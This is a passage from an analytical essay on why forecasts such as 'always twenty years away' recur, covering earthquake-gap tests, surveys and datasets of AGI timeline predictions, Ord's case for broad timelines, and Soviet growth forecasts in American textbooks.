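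They traced the excess to three causes, and two of these could affect forecasts of inventions. Nishenko had chosen some zones because they had had two or more earthquakes in earlier centuries, which made earthquakes there seem more frequent than they were. He had also left out the open intervals before the first recorded earthquake and after the last one. That is the same mistake as averaging only the four technologies that arrived. (The third cause was an assumption that each zone releases all its strain in earthquakes of one size.)

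Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test with ten years of data, and the forecasts failed again. When they also counted earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller, the total matched the forecasts. But the forecasts still did worse than a model with constant hazard rates, because they gave the wrong probabilities to individual zones. Loosening the definition of an event can make the total match without making the forecast good, so the arrival of AGI on schedule under a looser definition would not by itself show that the forecast was good.

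Rong and colleagues also tested a 1979 forecast that ranked zones partly by how long they had been quiet, on the assumption that the hazard rate rises until an earthquake is "due". Over the next 20 years, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more struck only four or five of the 17 zones in the highest category, but nearly half of the zones in two lower categories. If the top zones had been one and a half times as likely to have an earthquake as those lower zones, the chance of so few being struck would have been about 0.03%. They note that a single region such as California has too few large earthquakes for a test like this. There is even less evidence for judging whether fusion is "due" after 70 years of research.

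### Forty-one forecasts of one event

A critic might try to increase the number of tests by counting every forecast of the same event. Suppose an expert says "twenty years" once a year from year 0 to year 40, and the event still hasn't happened by year 60. The event has then missed all 41 expected dates. If the hazard rate is 5% a year, the chance of missing each date was 36.8%, and multiplying the 41 chances together gives about 1 in 600 quadrillion.

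That calculation is wrong because the waiting periods overlap. The forecasts from years 0 and 1 share 19 of their 20 years. The whole record covers just 60 years at 5% a year, which gives a total hazard of 3 and a 5% chance that the event still hasn't happened. The forecasts from years 0, 20 and 40 don't overlap, and using only those gives the same answer, since 0.368³ is also 5%. Asking more people doesn't help either, because 100 experts who make the same forecast are all waiting for the same event over the same years.

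Even separate periods aren't independent when the hazard rate is unknown. Each period that passes without the event makes the problem look harder, so the next is more likely to pass without it too. Under the gamma prior, the chance that the first 20 years pass without the event is 30%. If they do, the chance for the next 20 is 42%, and if those do too, the chance for the 20 after that is 51%.

Real data sets can have the same problem. Tetlock and colleagues had 25-year forecasts on 42 questions about nuclear weapons, and the event happened in five cases. But those five cases came from only three countries, because the forecasters answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997.

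### The technologies that are left

People say "always twenty years away" only about things that haven't arrived. Suppose experts correctly give each of 100 technologies a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, so that the expected wait for any that haven't arrived is always 20 years. After 40 years, about 86 have arrived, on average around year 14, six years ahead of the original forecast. People use them and forget the forecasts. For each of the 14 or so that still haven't arrived, the experts justifiably said "twenty years" in year 0, year 20 and year 40.

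Someone who looks for a technology that experts have called 20 years away for 40 years will find one of these 14. They would also find one if the experts were badly biased, so finding one is almost no evidence about experts in general. The number of technologies still missing would be informative, because if the true mean wait were 60 years, about 51 of the 100 would be missing in year 40 instead of 14. But counting them requires a list of everything else that experts called 20 years away at the same time, and the saying doesn't include one.

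One remedy is to freeze the list today and count only from now on. Of 14 technologies still missing in year 40, about five should still be missing in year 60 if the mean wait is 20 years, and about ten if it is 60 years.

Even with this selection, a long wait is evidence about a particular technology. Suppose half of the 100 had a mean wait of 20 years and the other half a mean of 60. About four fifths of those that still hadn't arrived by year 40 would be from the slower half. Fusion's long wait is therefore good evidence that fusion is hard, but poor evidence that experts are generally too optimistic.

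### Bias or bad luck?

We can't work out how biased forecasters were from a single event that hasn't happened. Suppose the experts say "twenty years" when the true mean is b times as long, with a constant hazard rate. The chance of waiting at least 60 years is then e^(−3/b), which is 5% for b = 1, 22% for b = 2, 37% for b = 3 and 74% for b = 10. The chance keeps rising towards 100% as b grows, so the bias that best fits the wait is infinite. That isn't credible without other evidence, so an observer needs a prior, which is a view of how likely different amounts of bias are before taking the wait into account.

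The choice of prior determines the conclusion. The next table includes only two hypotheses, that the experts were unbiased or that the true mean was three times their forecast.

| Chance of bias before the wait | Chance of bias after 60 years without the event |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% |

After 60 years of missed dates, someone who trusts the experts can still reasonably think bad luck is the better explanation, while a sceptic can be nearly sure of bias. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar stalemate over whether anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, in which neither side has specified its priors or how much future data would change its mind. They propose that the two camps negotiate bets in advance.

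It is even harder to show that the experts should have known better. The forecasters with the easy and hard hypotheses gave "hard" a probability of 1/9. After 60 years of waiting, the odds that the problem is hard have gone from 8 to 1 against to about 28 to 1 in favour. But the forecasters did allow for a hard problem, and one-in-nine chances come up fairly often. To accuse them of optimism, a critic has to argue that they should have given the hard case more weight at the start. If the critic would have given it one half, the wait is only 4.4 times as probable under the critic's prior as under the forecasters', so it is much weaker evidence that they should have expected a hard problem than that the problem was hard.

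A better answer would require either the technical evidence available at the time or the same forecasters' record on other problems. Those problems have to be similar because the direction of bias can change with the subject. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons but underestimated how many borders would change.

Few old forecasts are precise enough to help. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found that the forecasters had rarely stated their confidence in numbers and had often worded their predictions too vaguely to check. In most cases it also had no simple baseline for comparison. One example in its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* is a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". We can't calculate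 a likelihood ratio for that forecast without a definition of such a machine or a probability for the date.

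## What the records of repeated forecasts show

Few old forecasts included probabilities, but many included dates, and researchers have collected them. The largest collections are about AI. They can show whether forecasters as a group kept predicting that the event was the same number of years away, but they are much less useful for explaining why.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them predicted when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He left dates uncorrected when predictors gave them only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, because the two kinds were about equally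 common.

The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between them were common, and seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular claims. The first is that predictions always put AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence that people prefer that range. The second claim, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them (22%).

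They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same pattern as the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably contained the same errors. This inference is weak because a forecaster with a memoryless distribution should give the same number of years after a missed date as before it, so old and new predictions can look alike even if no forecaster was careless. The 15 are also an odd sample, because a 20-year prediction could have failed by 2012 only if someone made it before 1992.

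Reducing each forecast to one year also discards its tail. Armstrong's method would record "20 years away" both for someone who thought AI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years and for someone with a memoryless forecast and a median of 20 years. If AI still hadn't arrived 20 years later, only the second person would be right to repeat the forecast, but nobody could tell from the database which person was which.

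The wording of a forecast can also affect the date recorded for it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart under Armstrong's rules. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year in which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. On its cleaned version of the data, this moved the median date from 2030 to 2037 and the mean from 2046 to 2067, though a few extreme answers dominate the mean.

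### Who counted as an expert

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how people had reached their predictions, and exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority". An AI researcher who used a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts would have counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

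Armstrong then recounted the predictions using four groups from AI Impacts' version of the data:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, so it matters who is speaking when a date is presented as the view of "experts". Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he warned that the data were very sparse. The 13% in the "others" row is probably one person out of eight.

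The evidence that predictions kept AI a constant number of years away is also weaker than the original database suggested. AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the distance to AI was only 0.13. Taken at face value, this means the predicted date moved back by about a year every year. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect. The six made before 1980 all put AI closer than the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so if the distance has changed since then, it has grown.

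### Why a crowd might keep saying "twenty years"

Armstrong and Sotala discuss an incentive much like the one Bostrom suggests: experts who predict an event 15 to 25 years away get credit now and probably won't be proved wrong during their careers. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong suggests that they may not even need to retire first, because people check predictions so rarely that experts only have to wait for theirs to be forgotten.

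If people chose dates that fell after their own retirement, younger predictors would put AI further away than older ones. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how far away they put AI, which is practically zero. This result counts against both the retirement explanation and the Maes-Garreau law, but not against the idea that predictors rely on people forgetting.

AI Impacts compared public statements with anonymous surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. For AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one set of interviews. But about half of the surveys showed no clear difference, and the gap may exist because people with surprising opinions are more likely to publish them, rather than because anyone adjusts their views in public.

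A group's average forecast can also stay the same number of years away because its members change. Suppose forecasters join a field at a steady rate. Each one says on joining that AI is 20 years away, never changes that date, and leaves after 20 years. At any time, the members' dates are spread evenly between zero and 20 years away, so the average is always 10 years. The average date moves a year later every year, even though no forecaster changes their own. A reporter who interviewed only newcomers would hear "20 years" every time.

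Something like this may have happened among AI researchers. The median date from the seven who made predictions before 2000 was 1988, while the median from the sixteen who made them later was 2051. For futurists, the corresponding medians were 2031 and 2030. These figures don't show whether any AI researcher changed their mind, because the early researchers may have stuck to their dates and then stopped making predictions.

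The meaning of the event could have changed too, since the database mixes dates for weaker and stronger kinds of AI. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What repeated interviews would show |
|---|---|
| Updating on the wait | Each person's date slips at the rate their earlier probabilities implied |
| A safe distance | The distance stays the same, whatever hazard rate the person gave before |
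| Turnover | Each person's date stays put, but newcomers give later dates |
| Changing definitions | Dates for the old definition stay put, but people now quote dates for a harder one |

The interviewer would have to ask for several probabilities, including the probability that the event never happens, and keep the definition of the event fixed. They would also have to record what news each person had heard, because good news can hide how the wait affects a forecast. The closest existing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who answer questions every month. The panel's eighth wave ran in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel will have to run for many more years to show how its members respond to a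 long wait.

### Surveys that repeat the question

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys used a different question and different respondents, so subtracting these dates from newer ones wouldn't meaningfully measure how fast the forecasts are slipping.

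AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers are more comparable because they repeat the same main question, about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the year by which the forecast gave this a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, it was reportedly 2042.

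In *Broad timelines*, Ord reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. More recently, between August 2025 and July 2026, the site's median date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028.

| Series | Change in the forecast | Slip rate, in years per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | −13 |
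| AI researchers, October 2023 to December 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | about −4 |
| Metaculus, AGI, over five years | 50 years away to 5 | about −8 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", 11 months | April 2027 to August 2028 | about +1.5 |

Waiting alone can't produce a negative slip rate, so the top three rows must reflect news or a change in who answered. There was plenty of news, including the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. "Always twenty years away" is a poor description of AI forecasts since 2022, whether or not it fits the older ones. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that even "long" timelines have become short. A long timeline once meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, but in 2025 a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work counted as long.

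The last row does look like forecast creep. The median was about 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that the event hadn't happened, a slip rate of 1.5 would mean they thought its hazard rate during those months was about 1.5 times what it would be around the median date. People who expect AI either soon or after a long delay could believe this.

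Metaculus also has a question about the "first general AI", a more demanding milestone, and its median moved much less over the same months. What forecasters learned from waiting could explain the difference. If they thought the harder milestone had almost no chance of happening that year, they would have learned little when it didn't. But disappointing news about the easier milestone could also explain it.

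All these comparisons are limited because the people making the forecasts change over time. Anyone can join or leave a Metaculus question, and AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading venues, not a fixed panel. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues got answers from 2,778 of these researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. This check can detect an unrepresentative sample, but it can't show whether any individual changed their predicted date. Turnover in a single year probably can't explain most of the 13-year change, but turnover could much more easily explain the 16-month change on Metaculus.

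### Where the tail comes from

Published survey results usually include a smooth curve that gives the probability of AI by each future year. Analysts, not respondents, draw this curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, traced how they produced it.

Each respondent gave three numbers. Half of them said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. The median answers to the question about tasks in 2023 imply quite different hazard rates:

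| Form of the question | Median answers | Average hazard rate in each successive period |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 2.1%, 3.9% and 5.4% a year |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% | 1.1%, 2.5% and 1.7% a year |

The 50% date is 20 years away in one row and 40 in the other. This 20-year difference due to wording is larger than the 13 years by which the date moved between surveys. Wording doesn't explain that movement, because each survey used both versions of the question. It also affects how fast the forecast should creep. In the top row the hazard rate keeps rising, so the median date should slip by less than a year per year. In the bottom row the hazard rate rises and then falls, so the date could later slip faster. Each figure is a separate median, so there may be no single researcher who holds either set of beliefs.

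The original analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to turn them into a curve. Here the distribution describes the wait itself, not a forecaster's uncertainty about a constant hazard rate. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

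Fitting a gamma distribution also rules out thick tails, because its hazard rate always settles at a fixed level above zero. Each person's fitted curve must therefore eventually behave like the atom's, whatever that person believes. The date by which someone gives the event a 90% chance doesn't show how the last tenth of the probability is spread, although the mean depends heavily on that spread.

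Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that matched all three answers exactly. He expected this to be an improvement, but it hardly changed the combined forecast. The poor fits matter for anyone who wants to know what a particular expert should say in 50 years, and much less for the published 50% date. Two other choices had far larger effects:

| What the forecast is about, and how analysts combined the answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
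|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of the probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the 50% date more than 60 years later, even though machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, or nearly every one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of these dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. If writers switched to the date for occupations, the reported "expert forecast" would move decades later without any expert changing their mind.

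The mean and the median also treat disagreement differently. Taking the mean of the probabilities is like treating each expert as a hypothesis in a mixture, which makes sense if we don't know whom to trust. The sceptics then give the forecast a long tail, and their weight grows if AI doesn't arrive. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the sceptics are, and it gives a narrower forecast. Adamczewski chose the median but had very little confidence that it was better.

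### The case for broad timelines

In *Broad timelines*, Ord thinks that almost everyone should spread their probability across a wide range of dates for when AI will transform the world. His reason is that well-informed people disagree about the date, and they rely on evidence from different fields that no one person can judge well. Anyone with a narrow forecast must therefore think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly. Many people on either side also have broad distributions themselves. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

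A forecast that broad should creep a lot. Suppose the later half of Ord's distribution is roughly lognormal, with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2126. If it hasn't arrived by 2038, his median should be about 2063. His median would have moved from 12 years away in 2026 to about 25 years away in 2038, without any error or bad news.

A forecast this broad is hard to refute by waiting. By 2038, Ord's total stated hazard would be only 0.7, and it wouldn't reach 2.3, the level that a calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of reaching, until about 2126. That doesn't justify more confidence than the evidence allows, so we'll have to judge such forecasts by their reasoning and by the forecaster's record on other questions.

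The replies to Ord mostly accept that the uncertainty is wide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He says deferring to other experts would widen this distribution and lengthen the median, but not by much. He mainly disagrees with Ord about what to do. He thinks most people should prepare for short timelines, because they can have more influence in those cases and the work would still be useful if AI came later.

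Another commenter thought Ord should have narrowed his range to something closer to the estimates of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. But by Ord's argument, a narrower range requires a reason to discount the people who disagree. Ord's examples of the threshold include AI that could take over from humanity, AI that makes half of people permanently unemployable and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. One commenter raised what seems a stronger objection, that these could happen years apart and would need three separate distributions. Some of the width of Ord's range may therefore reflect uncertainty about which event he is forecasting, which evidence about the pace of AI won't remove.

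### Forecasts that have come due

Short-term forecasts offer some feedback before the main event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The group that expected it later did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about whether large benchmark improvements will soon lead to broader effects on society. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. A good record over one year can show that a forecaster follows the field closely, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the tail of their distribution.

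Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score to grade the forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders, which covered periods of up to 25 years. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and the other forecasters scored 0.057. On border changes and secession, specialists in that subject scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092, a difference too small to matter.

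Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders. The groups were small, with only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as proliferation specialists, and the researchers list the rushed answers and crude measure of expertise among the study's shortcomings.

The study still shows that experts can know something about events 25 years ahead, but it's less encouraging for people trying to predict when something will be invented. The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. Someone forecasting the first AGI has no similar list to sort and must get the timing of a single event right.

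### The Soviet economy that was always about to catch up

In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson wrote that the Soviet Union's gross national product was about half that of the United States but growing faster. On his figures, it could overtake American output as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the dates moved back in later editions, reaching 2002 and 2012 by 1980. Over those 19 years, the earlier date slipped 18 years and the later one 15, giving slip rates of 0.95 and 0.79.

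Such rates would be unremarkable for an event that could happen at any time. But an economy half the size of another has practically no chance of overtaking it for the first decade or more, so the passage of time alone should hardly move the forecast date. News can move it, but a good forecaster should expect good and bad news to balance.

Samuelson could also measure progress every year. Soviet output started at half the American level, so to catch up in 23 to 36 years it had to grow about 1.9 to 3.0 percentage points a year faster than American output. At that pace, it would have reached 72% to 89% of the American level by 1980. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that American textbooks between 1960 and 1980 contradicted themselves by reporting faster Soviet growth while keeping the ratio between the two economies constant.

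If the ratio was still one half in 1980, the new dates required a growth advantage of about 2.2 to 3.2 points a year. The new forecast assumed slightly faster catching up than the old one, even though the textbooks' own ratios showed no catching up in the previous two decades. Similarly, Campbell McConnell's textbook, a rival to Samuelson's, put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and again in 1990, after at least ten editions that reported faster Soviet growth.

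If each edition used new, lower estimates of Soviet output, the economy could have been growing quickly from a smaller base than anyone had realised, but that could excuse only one revision. After several revisions in the same direction, an author should expect the current estimate to be too high as well, and should lower it before the next edition. Samuelson offered little explanation beyond remarks about "bad weather".

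Economists disagree about why the error lasted. Levy and Peart attribute much of it to a simple model that assumed both economies were efficient, so the one that invested more had to grow faster. They point out that textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left than Samuelson but paid more attention to Soviet institutions, avoided the mistake. In *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* (Bet On It), Bryan Caplan suspects that left-wing sympathy mattered more and wants a comparison that includes right-wing economists. Either explanation would account for why Samuelson was slow to learn, because people who trust a model or hope for a political outcome can see contrary data as a temporary setback.

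Samuelson could have learned from the record without giving up the model entirely. If in 1980 he had averaged the growth advantage he assumed in 1961 with the advantage of zero implied by the constant ratio, he would have halved the advantage and doubled the time needed to catch up. His new dates would have been 2026 and 2052.
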